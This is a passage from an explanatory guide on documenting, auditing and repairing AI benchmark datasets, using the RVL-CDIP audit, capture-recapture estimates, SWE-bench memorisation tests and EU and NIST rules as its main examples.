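A missing fact may also be in the paper that introduced the dataset. Arda and colleagues found that in the 102 such papers whose records people had checked, an average of 21.7 of the 30 Croissant fields had an answer. Authors left out 11.9% of the core information and 35.6% of the responsible-AI information. In the full set of 602 papers, more than 90% discussed the dataset's limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the dates of collection. The full set is weaker evidence because a language model filled in the records for the other 500 papers and nobody checked them.

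Papers therefore seem to contain much more than download pages do. The two studies used different datasets and asked different questions, and "limitations" is a broader heading than "uses to avoid", so the comparison is only suggestive. But someone who downloads a dataset without reading its paper will probably miss warnings that its makers wrote down. Copying those warnings to the download page would take a few minutes.

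A website's form also has a large effect on what dataset makers write down. Rondina and colleagues found licence information on every page they examined from OpenML and UCI, which have a place for it, but on only 48% of the pages from Hugging Face. All of the Hugging Face pages had information about updates, and none of the OpenML or UCI pages did. Websites could start collecting information about which uses the makers advise against by adding a field for it.

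The lowest figure comes from Reuel and colleagues, who found that the median benchmark among 635 had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, equivalent to three of 28 fields. Much of the information came from cards that software had generated from papers and websites, and only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark had none, so the figure partly measures how much the software gathered, and the makers of a typical benchmark may have documented more.

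Their evidence about published scores is stronger. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the limit on answer length. When developers and outsiders both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the chosen threshold of 5% in about half of the cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores the number of items in a benchmark.

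### Forms that are complete but uninformative

Authors can fill in every box of a datasheet without telling readers anything useful. They can answer a question about how they checked for harmful content by saying they "followed best practices". The MANBench answer about board approval, for instance, gave no evidence. Authors can also write something false, and the datasheet will look just as complete.

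*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality. Their questions are open-ended and come with no standard for a good answer. Conference checklists, by contrast, allow only "yes", "no" or "not applicable", so they can't record, for example, that people labelled some items and a model labelled the rest. Reviewers often lack the time or guidance to interpret the answers, and the exercise can become a formality.

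DataRubrics is a proposed standard with ten dimensions, such as the source of the data, the annotators' guidelines and quality assurance, and written criteria for judging each one. Either people or a language model can apply it. A common standard would make it harder to pass off a vague sentence as an answer, and the scores would let reviewers compare datasets.

DataRubrics is mainly a tool for assessing quality, and none of its dimensions is specifically about consent or privacy. Winata and colleagues apply it to papers, so a model using the rubric scores the authors' account of their work. An author who invents a second round of checking could receive a better score than one who honestly reports a single round. The rubric is useful for finding thin descriptions, but someone still has to compare the descriptions with the data.

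TEDI deals with empty claims more simply, by giving each indicator four possible answers: "not applicable", "no", "yes", and "yes with evidence or justification". If the documentation mentions that participants gave consent voluntarily, the answer is "yes". If it also includes the message participants received, the answer becomes "yes with evidence or justification". An auditor can then read the message and decide whether participants were free to refuse.

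The distinction shows an auditor where to start. Hutiri and colleagues stress that even the best answer describes the documentation and doesn't confirm that the dataset meets an ethical standard. For example, a documented licence may conflict with the licences of the original material. Their results for the 114 datasets don't separate claims with evidence from claims without it, so the share with evidence could be much lower than the share with a mention.

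Automatic tools make the problem more pressing. Filling in forms is tedious, and 16% of authors in the 2025 NeurIPS track for datasets reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and producing Croissant files. Arda and colleagues offer a program that drafts the Croissant file from the paper and lets authors correct it. This saves work and may include facts that authors would forget to copy. But the draft repeats the paper's claims, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

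People can also disagree about what a field means. The annotators who checked the Croissant records agreed on a dataset's "publisher" slightly less often than chance would predict. Some named the website that hosted the dataset, some the conference, and others the authors' employer. If people can't agree on who published a dataset, their answers under "ethical concerns" should be treated with caution. Each field needs a definition and at least one example.

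### A vague statement made checkable

Suppose a benchmark contains 5,000 questions from an online health forum, and its ethics statement reads:

> Experts carefully reviewed our dataset, and we removed content that raised ethical concerns.

Here is a checkable account of the same review, with invented figures:

> We took 5,000 questions from the forum's public archive. The people who wrote them did not consent to this use, and we did not ask an ethics board to review the project. A nurse and a privacy specialist, neither of them an author, each read the same 1,000 randomly chosen questions. They looked for details that could identify a patient and for remarks that demean a group, following the definitions in our guidelines file. We mixed in 40 extra questions with known problems, and between them the reviewers found 36. At least one reviewer flagged 14 of the 1,000 real questions, and both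 flagged six of those (kappa 0.60). We removed nine and kept five, for reasons we give in the removals file. We estimate that about 40 similar problems remain in the 4,000 questions nobody read.

The reviewers found nine real problems in the 1,000 questions they checked and recognised 90% of the planted ones, so those questions probably contained about ten real problems. That rate gives the estimate of 40 for the other 4,000 questions. Because nine is a small count, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 20 to 75.

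Both statements could describe the same review, but the second is much less reassuring. It shows that the authors should have read the other 4,000 questions, or at least searched them for patients' details, before release. Having to write the last sentence might have made the authors realise this.

An outsider can also test the second statement, but not the first, which contains no prediction that could be wrong. Someone who reads 300 of the unread questions using the same guidelines should find about three problems. If they find 15, either the reviewers missed far more than the authors believed or the original sample was not random.

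On TEDI's scale, both versions would earn a "yes" for mentioning that people read the items. Only the second could earn "yes with evidence", and only if the files exist. The dataset's creators should keep patients' details out of a public removals file. They can publish the type of problem and the reason for each decision, and show the original text only to auditors who agree to keep it confidential.

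### What the law and official guidance require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets data-governance duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and these duties cover testing data as well as training data. Providers must address where the data came from, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what they assume it measures. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

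The duty to state what the data measures is close to what Bean and colleagues recommend, but it applies to the company that provides the system. A university team that publishes a benchmark doesn't take on the duty if a company later uses the benchmark to test hiring software. The company would have a reason to choose a benchmark with good records, because it would otherwise have to reconstruct them. The Act also requires technical documentation, which can include datasheets, but the provider keeps this for regulators and doesn't have to publish it.

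An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The summary names the main collections of data and describes other sources in general terms. It may show that a developer trained on a particular public dataset, but it isn't detailed enough to rule out contamination by individual benchmark questions. The duty doesn't require anyone to document benchmarks.

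The main American text is NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, so it is more relevant to published scores than to how benchmark items are collected. The NIST centre responsible for the draft has since become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

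NIST AI 800-2 still seems to have been a draft in July 2026. That month, an international network of government institutes, with members from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance on automated evaluations. The guidance, announced in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), still links to the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2.

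The network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026), doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. So people making a new benchmark who want a standard for the dataset itself have to rely mostly on the researchers' formats and on their conference's requirements, which vary. According to Winata and colleagues, in 2025 neither ICML nor ICLR, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a checklist or datasheet for a new dataset, and the major computer-vision conferences didn't actively encourage one.

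## How is a full audit of a benchmark carried out?

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: finding out which harms matter, setting a standard, measuring the dataset against it, and telling the people who can act on the result. The audit ends with a published account that others can check. Most of the work is in the third stage, where auditors must write down what the labels mean before they can count the wrong ones, and correct the wrong ones before they can tell how much those errors distort scores.

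Larson and Leach's audit of RVL-CDIP, published in October 2026, includes nearly every step of a full audit. It combines five of their earlier papers with new experiments, so the steps below are not in the order they carried them out.

### Fix the scope and trace the origin

The auditor first chooses which release of the benchmark to examine and which problems to look for. Larson and Leach chose RVL-CDIP, a benchmark that research on document classification relies on. Of the 34 papers they surveyed that report results on it, 23 used no other dataset to test document classification. They looked for six problems: personal data, wrong labels, test pages that also appear in the training data, marks that reveal the correct label, a narrow range of documents, and differences in how researchers extract text from the pages. Of these, only personal data is an ethical problem. They did not look for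 demeaning content, although the pages include decades of tobacco advertising, so the audit is not evidence that the benchmark contains none.

The next step is to find out how the data came to exist. Most of the problems with the RVL-CDIP benchmark follow from its source, a collection of about seven million documents that American tobacco companies had to release because of lawsuits.

| Fact about the origin | Problem to expect | What Larson and Leach found |
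|---|---|---|
| Companies handed over internal files, including personnel records | Personal data | Sensitive details on 15,956 of 400,000 pages |
| Somebody sorted the documents into categories afterwards, for legal use | Wrong labels | About 10.5% of labels wrong |
| The same pages were scanned repeatedly, and offices reuse forms | Test pages that models have already seen | A near-duplicate in the training data for 35.2% of test pages |
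| Lawyers stamped a code on each page to keep track of it | A shortcut to the answer | 69% accuracy from the codes alone |
| One industry, on paper, before 2006 | Poor results on other documents | Image models lose 16 to 28 points on documents from elsewhere |

The link between origin and defects is easier to see in hindsight, and Larson and Leach describe it as a hypothesis that one case supports well. But an auditor can still use this kind of table to decide where to begin. Other sources have their own typical defects. Questions from an old exam, for example, probably have answers online.

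Tracing the origin also shows which other datasets have the same problem. Four other datasets draw on the same archive, and Larson and Leach found Social Security numbers in all of them.

### Write the criteria that the original lacked

RVL-CDIP's creators chose its 16 categories partly because each had at least 25,000 examples in the archive, and they never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach therefore had to write definitions before they could call any label wrong.

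They read 1,000 pages from each category and described what they saw. Where two categories overlapped, they counted how often the shared kind of page appeared in each. Scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so the new criteria put cheques under "budget". They kept revising the criteria over the next two years of reading, whenever they found a page that the criteria didn't clearly place in a category.

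Some pages fit no category. One is a placeholder that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most copies of it are labeled "advertisement". The test set contains 54 copies, 11 of which have some other label. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classify all 54 copies as advertisements.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as personal data. The team based its eleven types on guidance from the US Department of Homeland Security and the rules of large institutions. It did not mark names, which appear on nearly every letter and memo, but it marked a birth date or identity number beside a name. It marked home addresses but not business addresses.

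An error rate is hard to interpret without the criteria used to count errors. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier audits that found faults in 6.9% and 50.1% of the tasks in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn a question into a database query. The gap comes partly from different methods and partly from different ideas of what counts as an error. Larson and Leach present their 10.5% as the error rate under their own criteria, which they published so that others can disagree with particular rules.

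### Choose between a sample and a full read

A sample is enough to estimate how common a problem is, but removing the problem means finding every case.

In 2023, Larson and Leach estimated from 16,000 training pages that 8.1% of labels were wrong, not counting pages that fit several categories. When they later read every page, the figure for the training pages was 9.0%, a larger difference than chance would explain. People who read a whole category see more borderline pages, and some mistakes are visible only in bulk, such as press releases being split between "news article" and "presentation". The team had also grown more familiar with the material. The leading models disagree with the labels on only 1% to 5% of test pages, so the 8.1% estimate was already enough to show that the benchmark couldn't rank them reliably, but correcting the labels required the full read.

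Estimates from a sample are also unstable when the problem is rare. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, looked for duplicates in a list of 858 restaurants. Of the 367,653 pairs of entries, 106 were duplicates. A 2% sample has about 7,300 pairs and, on average, two duplicates, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate for the whole list by 50 duplicates. Their estimates from four such samples varied widely, even with perfect checking.

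Larson and Leach wanted to release a version cleaned of personal data, so they needed to locate every identity number on every page.

### Combine tools with hand annotation, and measure agreement

Nine people marked the personal data in RVL-CDIP and the related datasets. Two annotators read about half of the RVL-CDIP pages, and the team's expert read the rest alone. The team ruled out crowdworkers, partly because of cost and partly because hiring them would have exposed thousands of Social Security numbers to many more strangers.

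Checking the labels was a separate project. Seven undergraduate volunteers reviewed all 400,000 pages over about two years, in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria for its label. The project lead then re-read every page marked "no" or "unsure" and a sample of those marked "yes", probably about 46,000 pages in total.

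Reading for one kind of problem at a time is sensible because people often miss a vague second target. The batches have a drawback, though, because people also tend to overlook rare things and some batches contained few errors. A batch of 1,000 letters contained roughly 310 wrong labels, but a batch of résumés contained only about 15. The reviewers may therefore have missed a larger share of the errors in the cleanest categories. The second reading would not have caught many of those, because the lead saw only a sample of the pages that the volunteers had passed. Larson and Leach accept that their error rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

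Agreement was 0.92 on whether a page contained sensitive data and 0.74 on whether a label was right, measured with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Both figures come from limited samples. The first is from two smaller datasets from the same archive, not from RVL-CDIP itself. The second is from 1,500 pages in five categories. These include letters and memos, the hardest pair to separate, but not budgets or invoices, which had the next highest error rates.

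Audits like this are rare because they take so much work. At an assumed 15 seconds a page, reading 400,000 pages once takes about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person. Reading half of them a second time adds five months, and repeating the process to look for a different problem doubles the total. Larson and Leach relied on volunteers for the label review, and they conclude that most benchmarks can't routinely be audited this way. Writing criteria and checking for duplicates when the benchmark was built would have taken far less work.

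Tools can reduce the amount of reading, provided that someone also checks a random sample by hand. The SALUS tool uses four AI models to generate separate queries for each BIRD task, then combines several signs that the reference query is wrong, such as all four queries returning the same result but the reference query returning a different one. It gives more weight to a model on the kinds of query where that model seems reliable. It estimated that 37% of the tasks in the whole development set were faulty. Zhou and colleagues also checked 200 random tasks themselves and found 68 faulty, or 34%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about seven percentage points, so the two results are consistent. These faults concern the quality of the data, but combining a tool with a hand-checked sample would also work for personal data.

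### Estimate what everyone missed

The most direct way to estimate what a review missed is to re-read a random sample of the items it passed. For example, if the engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro had read 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks and found five broken, they could have estimated that about 22 of the 445 were broken.

Auditors can also use a random sample to check an earlier clean-up. BIRD's makers released a corrected version in November 2025, after a review led by five doctoral students and engineers from industry. Zhou and colleagues looked up the 68 tasks they had found faulty in that version, and 47 were unchanged.

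Another method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between reviewers. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many of the next catch have marks. In an audit, the problems that the first reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals, and those that the second reviewer finds correspond to the next catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 problems, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If the second reviewer found 60% of all the problems, those 30 are 60% of the total, and the total is 50:

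40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together, the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different problems, so about 4 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Suppose the benchmark has ten more problems that neither reviewer can recognise, such as insults in a dialect neither speaks. The two lists and the estimate of 50 stay the same, but the true total is now 60, and 14 problems remain unfound instead of 4.

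Even if every problem can be found, the estimate will be too low when some are harder to find than others. If there are 50 easy problems, of which each of two reviewers finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 20%, then each reviewer finds 40 easy problems and 10 hard ones, and they share 32 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones. The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, instead of 100. The reviewers have found 66 problems between them and would conclude that about 8 are left, when there are 34. Both found mostly easy problems, so their lists overlap more and their reading looks more thorough than it was.

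Capture-recapture would also have given too low a total for the clinicians who marked identifying details in nursing notes. On average, one clinician found 81% of the details and two found 94%, so about 68% were on both clinicians' lists. The method would put the total at 0.81 × 0.81 ÷ 0.68, or 96.5% of the real number. A pair of clinicians relying on that estimate would have believed they had missed 2.5% of the details, when they had missed 6%.

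Software engineers have tested the method on documents with a known number of faults. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used records of specification inspections by professionals at NASA. One of the specifications, for a cash machine, was 17 pages long and contained 29 faults. The method's estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also conclude that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and they propose a correction based on past experience.

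Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare registers. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives a Norwegian example. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death at work, the doctor who signs the death certificate probably hears about it too, so the same deaths end up in several registers. Reviewers who talk to each other during an audit similarly produce overlapping findings. A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to assess whether two sources depend on each other. In a dataset audit, one of the three could be a program.

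False alarms raise the estimate. If the two reviewers in the first example each also flag ten harmless items, with no overlap, the formula gives 50 × 40 ÷ 24, or about 83 problems instead of 50. Chung and colleagues found that even a few false alarms can distort such estimates badly, and they developed a method that tracks changes in the majority verdict instead. For a small audit, it is simpler to confirm every flag before calculating. This can remove false alarms but not shared blind spots, which lower the estimate, so the result is best reported as a minimum.

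### Test for duplicates and shortcuts

In the next steps, auditors check whether a good score means what people think it means. These steps are mainly about quality, but a developer who trusts an inflated score may release a system that harms people.

If a test item also appears in the training data, a model can answer from memory. Larson and Leach looked for such pages in RVL-CDIP as follows:

1. They used a model to describe each page as a list of 512 numbers, chosen so that similar pages get similar lists.
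2. For each test page, they took the ten most similar training pages as candidates.
3. They compared the images by matching small distinctive points, and the texts by looking for long shared passages. A pair had to pass both comparisons to count.
4. They tried the method on 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand. Every pair it reported was a real match, and it found 83% of the real matches.

The result, 35.2% of test pages, is therefore a lower bound. The 83% is also slightly too high, because the hand-judged pairs all came from the candidates in step 2 and so exclude any match that step 2 missed. On the other hand, Larson and Leach count two copies of the same form as a match even if they are filled in with different details. This definition suits a test of whether a model recognises types of document, but it would be too broad for most other tasks.

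They also ran the method on the validation set, a separate part of the benchmark that researchers use to tune models. This took almost no extra work and gave a rate of 35.4%. Since the two rates are almost the same, the duplicates must be spread evenly through the whole benchmark, and shuffling the pages into new training and test sets would not help.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer without being relevant to the task, such as the lawyers' codes. These codes appear on about 92% of pages, and about 99.9% of the codes in the "handwritten" category begin with the digit 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone to measure how well they predict a page's category. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. CLIP, a general-purpose image model that was given the whole page but not trained on RVL-CDIP, was right 44% of the time.

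That shows only that a model could use the codes. To test whether existing models do, they erased the codes from the test pages and ran the models again. The image models they had trained lost 3 to 5 points, and a public model called Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. To check whether erasing the codes had simply made the pages harder to recognise, they gave the same pages to models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. All but one did slightly better without the codes, and the exception did worse only on folder covers, which are almost blank once the code is gone. This control is one of the most useful ideas in the audit, and it doesn't require training any models.

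### Test whether models have memorised the benchmark

Public benchmarks can also end up in the text and code used to train general models. Auditors usually can't search this training data, so they have to get their evidence from the models.

OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions don't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. Success on a faulty task can be a warning sign. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that passes has either made a lucky mistake or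 seen the code before.

To investigate further, OpenAI had one model question others about every task:

1. The questioner, GPT-5, received the task's identifier and description, the original developers' fix, and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get a second model to reveal details of the task. It could change its instructions and questions, and could even write the opening words of the other model's answer. The models it questioned were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.
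3. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task had come out, and graded the evidence of memorisation from "none" to "strong".
4. For strong cases, another judging model checked that the questioner had not given too much away.
5. People read the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models had memorised at least some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. When OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and weaker cases of memorisation, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

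The fourth step is essential because the questioner knows the answers and might hint at them. The method can confirm that a model has memorised a task but can't rule it out, because a model that reveals nothing may still have learned from the task. OpenAI's announcement gives examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorised, so readers can't work out how much the scores were inflated. The models may also have learned the fixes from the original public software projects rather than from the benchmark. The effect on the scores would be the same, but hiding the benchmark would not have been enough to prevent it.

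The audit left a version of this problem in RVL-CDIP. At least 22 of the 34 papers describe models that were pretrained on the archive the benchmark comes from, or on data derived from it. Larson and Leach did not measure how much this helps.

### Repair the data and score the models again

Larson and Leach repaired each problem separately so that they could measure the effects of the repairs alone and together. They corrected 1,166 of the 4,719 test pages with a wrong or doubtful label and removed the other 3,553, most of which fitted no category. They also left out test pages with a duplicate in the training data and painted over the codes in white.

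They replaced personal details with invented ones of the same kind. A program erased each marked detail and printed a false one in a matching typeface, at the same angle and with similar scanning marks. They did not use black boxes, which would have been simpler, because other researchers use these pages to test whether models can answer questions about them, and a box can cover the answer. Realistic replacements also partly protect any details the annotators missed, because a reader can no longer assume that a number on the page is real.

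To check that this did no damage, they ran a classifier on 445 résumés before and after, and none of its predictions changed. Using black boxes didn't change any predictions either, so the test is better evidence for removing personal data in general than for this particular method. It also covers only one classifier and one category, résumés, which had the fewest label errors of any category. But annotators had marked something on only 4% of the benchmark's pages, so a large effect elsewhere is unlikely.

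Next, they retrained 13 models on the repaired data and tested them. They also collected 1,002 documents from other sources, mostly recent ones that had never been on paper, to test the models outside the tobacco archive. The table shows some of the results. "Linear model" is a simple classifier that uses word counts and ready-made image features.

| Model | Original benchmark | All repairs | Other documents, original training | Other documents, repaired training |
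|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 89.3% | 90.2% | 61.4% | 70.2% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 93.4% | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| LayoutLM (text and layout) | 93.4% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 96.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout, images) | 94.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 96.1% |
| Linear model | 93.1% | 96.0% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Donut (images, not retrained) | 95.2% | 86.0% | 78.9% | – |

On the original benchmark, Donut ranks first and the linear model fourth. After the repairs, the linear model ranks second, and it ranks first on documents from other sources. Donut's drop is partly unfair, because Larson and Leach did not have the resources to retrain it without the codes.

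The original benchmark gave models credit for reproducing its labeling errors. On the 1,166 corrected pages, LayoutLMv3 with its original training gave the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the right one 16% of the time. The codes had helped models reproduce these errors. Erasing them lowered the models' performance most on pages where nothing in the content supported the label.

This is also why an auditor can't measure the effect of each repair separately and add them up to get the combined effect. Correcting the labels alone raised LayoutLMv3's score by 2.7 points, removing duplicates alone lowered it by 1.8, and removing the codes alone lowered it by 0.3. These changes add up to a gain of 0.6 points, but making all three repairs together raised the score by 1.7. One reason is that the test pages without duplicates had a higher share of wrong labels before the repairs.

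Auditors should also prepare the data the same way for every model they compare. RVL-CDIP consists of images, so anyone testing a text model has to extract the words first. Switching text-recognition programs changed accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while successive versions of LayoutLM differ by less than one point. Many of the published comparisons may therefore reflect the text-recognition program more than the model.

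Outsiders can rarely repeat the re-scoring with the original models, because only five of the 34 papers provide a trained classifier. Larson and Leach ask researchers who can't share a model to publish its prediction for every test page. Those predictions are enough to score the model against corrected labels.

### Publish the method and the findings

An audit should be published in enough detail for other people to dispute its specific findings. Larson and Leach released their criteria, their judgement on each of the 400,000 labels, the duplicate pairs, the pairs they judged by hand to set their thresholds, and the repaired pages.

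They did not release the positions of the personal details because the original benchmark is still available for download, and a list of positions would show a thief where to find the Social Security numbers. As a result, nobody can check the privacy counts page by page. Even describing the problem carries some risk, and they write that they hold their decision to do so "with less confidence than we would like".

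The records an audit produces also need to be checked for personal data. The team transcribed every code its program detected, and eight of the transcriptions had the format of a Social Security number. The team removed those before release, along with notes in which the label reviewers mentioned personal data.

### A reduced audit for a small team

Two people with a few weeks can still do most of these steps. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a single person's audit of all of SWE-Bench Pro, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, somewhat below OpenAI's figure of about 30%.

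| Step | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and origin | A one-page list of harms; a day spent tracing sources | Interviews and archive research |
| Criteria | Written rules with examples, drafted after reading 100 items | Rules for every rare case |
| Reading | 500 random items, read separately by both people; extra items from the riskiest group | A full read, unless the benchmark is small |
| Tools | A free detector for personal data, run on everything | Building new detectors |
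| Missed problems | Planted items; capture-recapture, reported as a minimum | Elaborate statistical models |
| Leakage and shortcuts | A search for close matches; a test of how far file names or other incidental details predict the answer; memory questions on 50 items | Retraining models without the shortcut |
| Repair | Removing or correcting the items found | Realistic replacement of details |
| Re-scoring | Scoring saved predictions again on the checked items | Training models again |
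| Publishing | Criteria, counts, and which items each person read | A public website or database |

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined how dataset makers check their labels. Only 18% of the papers with human labels reported an error rate, and most of those rates came from samples too small to be reliable. The paper recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or all of them if there are fewer. At a minute per item, two people who each read all 500 would need about 17 hours in total. If they find problems in 10% of the items, the rate in the whole benchmark is probably between 7% and 13%.

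The shortcut test can take a small team as little as an afternoon. Larson and Leach found that the file names in RVL-CDIP, which contain the lawyers' codes, are enough on their own to predict an image's category with 69% accuracy.

After a reduced audit, the team can report how common each problem on its list is under its published criteria, with a margin of error. If it finds no case of a problem in 500 random items, it can use the rule of three to say that probably fewer than 0.6% of items have that problem. It can report that certain models have memorised certain items, but it cannot say that other models have not. It also cannot claim to have removed every problem or predict how scores would change after a full repair. If the two team members built the benchmark themselves, they should call the work a self-review, because an audit has to be independent.

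## What should happen when an audit finds a problem?

When an audit finds faulty or harmful items, the dataset's maker usually has to decide what to do about them, because auditors rarely control the files. The options range from correcting one label to taking the whole dataset offline, though even that leaves more copies in circulation than people might expect.

### Choosing a remedy

In the table below, retiring a benchmark means advising people to stop using it but leaving the files available, and withdrawing it means taking the files down.

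| Remedy | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer or label is known | Old copies keep the error |
| De-identify | The task doesn't need the private details | Details the reviewers missed; original copies |
| Restrict access | The material is lawful to hold but easy to misuse | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Issue a new version | Any item has changed | People may compare scores from different versions |
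| Retire | The scores no longer mean what people think | Anyone can go on using it |
| Withdraw | Nobody should hold the material, or nobody can find all of it | Copies, derived datasets and trained models |

If possessing an image is a crime, a dataset's maker has to remove it, however useful it is. Otherwise, the maker needs to consider how badly an item could hurt someone and whether the dataset can be repaired. A Social Security number can lead to identity theft, while a memo mislabeled as a letter only distorts a score. Repair requires finding every case. This took years of reading for RVL-CDIP, and the makers of Tiny Images judged it impossible for their dataset.

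If the problem may be serious, the dataset's maker should pause downloads before deciding anything else, as LAION did. The maker can easily resume downloads later but can't easily recall copies that people have already downloaded.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark fully or partially. Models may score close to the maximum or have memorised the answers. The classes may be badly unbalanced, or too many labels may be wrong. The task may have become irrelevant, its assumptions may no longer hold, or the meaning of its labels may have shifted. The list sets no thresholds. It is open to additions and needs them, because none of the seven reasons concerns privacy or consent.

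Retiring part of a benchmark makes sense when the faults are concentrated there. San Joaquin and colleagues cite the finding that 57% of the virology questions examined in MMLU had errors, a far higher rate than in the benchmark as a whole. Dropping the virology questions would remove some of the worst material with little loss to the benchmark.

Benchmark makers may be reluctant to retire their own work, and companies have little reason to abandon a benchmark on which their models do well. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government agencies or industry panels retire a benchmark too. The makers could appeal to a named contact, with a deadline for an answer, and propose a partial retirement.

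### What happens to old scores

Suppose a model answered 400 of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%, and the maker then removes 20 faulty questions. If the model got all 20 right, its new score is 380 ÷ 480, or 79.2%. If it got all 20 wrong, its new score is 400 ÷ 480, or 83.3%. Anyone who has the model's saved answers can calculate the exact score without running the model again. Without saved answers, readers can't tell whether two models that were less than four points apart have switched order.

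Researchers often avoid this trouble by keeping the faulty version. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-labelled the images used to test models on the ImageNet challenge and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Several teams had already published corrections, but most researchers still use the 2012 labels. The earlier corrections also disagree with one another, so a score based on any one of them is comparable with very few others.

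This is a problem of quality rather than ethics, but it shows the drawback of keeping the old version. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained specifically to classify images and by 5–6% for models that handle both images and text. The old labels had apparently put the image-and-text models at a disadvantage. Part of the rise may come from more generous scoring, since a third of the images show objects from several categories and the new labels accept any of them. Volkov and colleagues therefore also offer a stricter test on cropped images that each contain one labelled object.

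A good correction lets people see what changed. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark about long documents, includes a record of each correction and a copy of the original file for comparison. It also lists about 95 questions on which a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but which the authors left unchanged because they couldn't prove the key wrong. They had looked for errors only among questions where one system's confident answer was marked wrong, so they don't know the error rate of the whole benchmark.

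*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of published scores, proposes never editing a record, so a corrected score gets a new record and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. A score based on faulty data gets a "retracted" flag and a short reason. This works well for scores and wrong answers, but for personal data the public record has to leave out the old values, or it would preserve what the maker wanted to remove.

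### What happened to three datasets of faces and people

The best evidence on withdrawal is now five years old. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed what became of three datasets:

- **Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW)**, from 2007, contains faces from Yahoo News articles. It stayed online, but in 2019 its website added a warning against using it to judge whether a program is fit for commercial use.
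- **MS-Celeb-1M**, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, has about 10 million images of "celebrities", many of whom were fairly ordinary people.
- **DukeMTMC**, also from 2016, contains video of people on the campus of Duke University, for testing programs that follow a person from one camera to the next.

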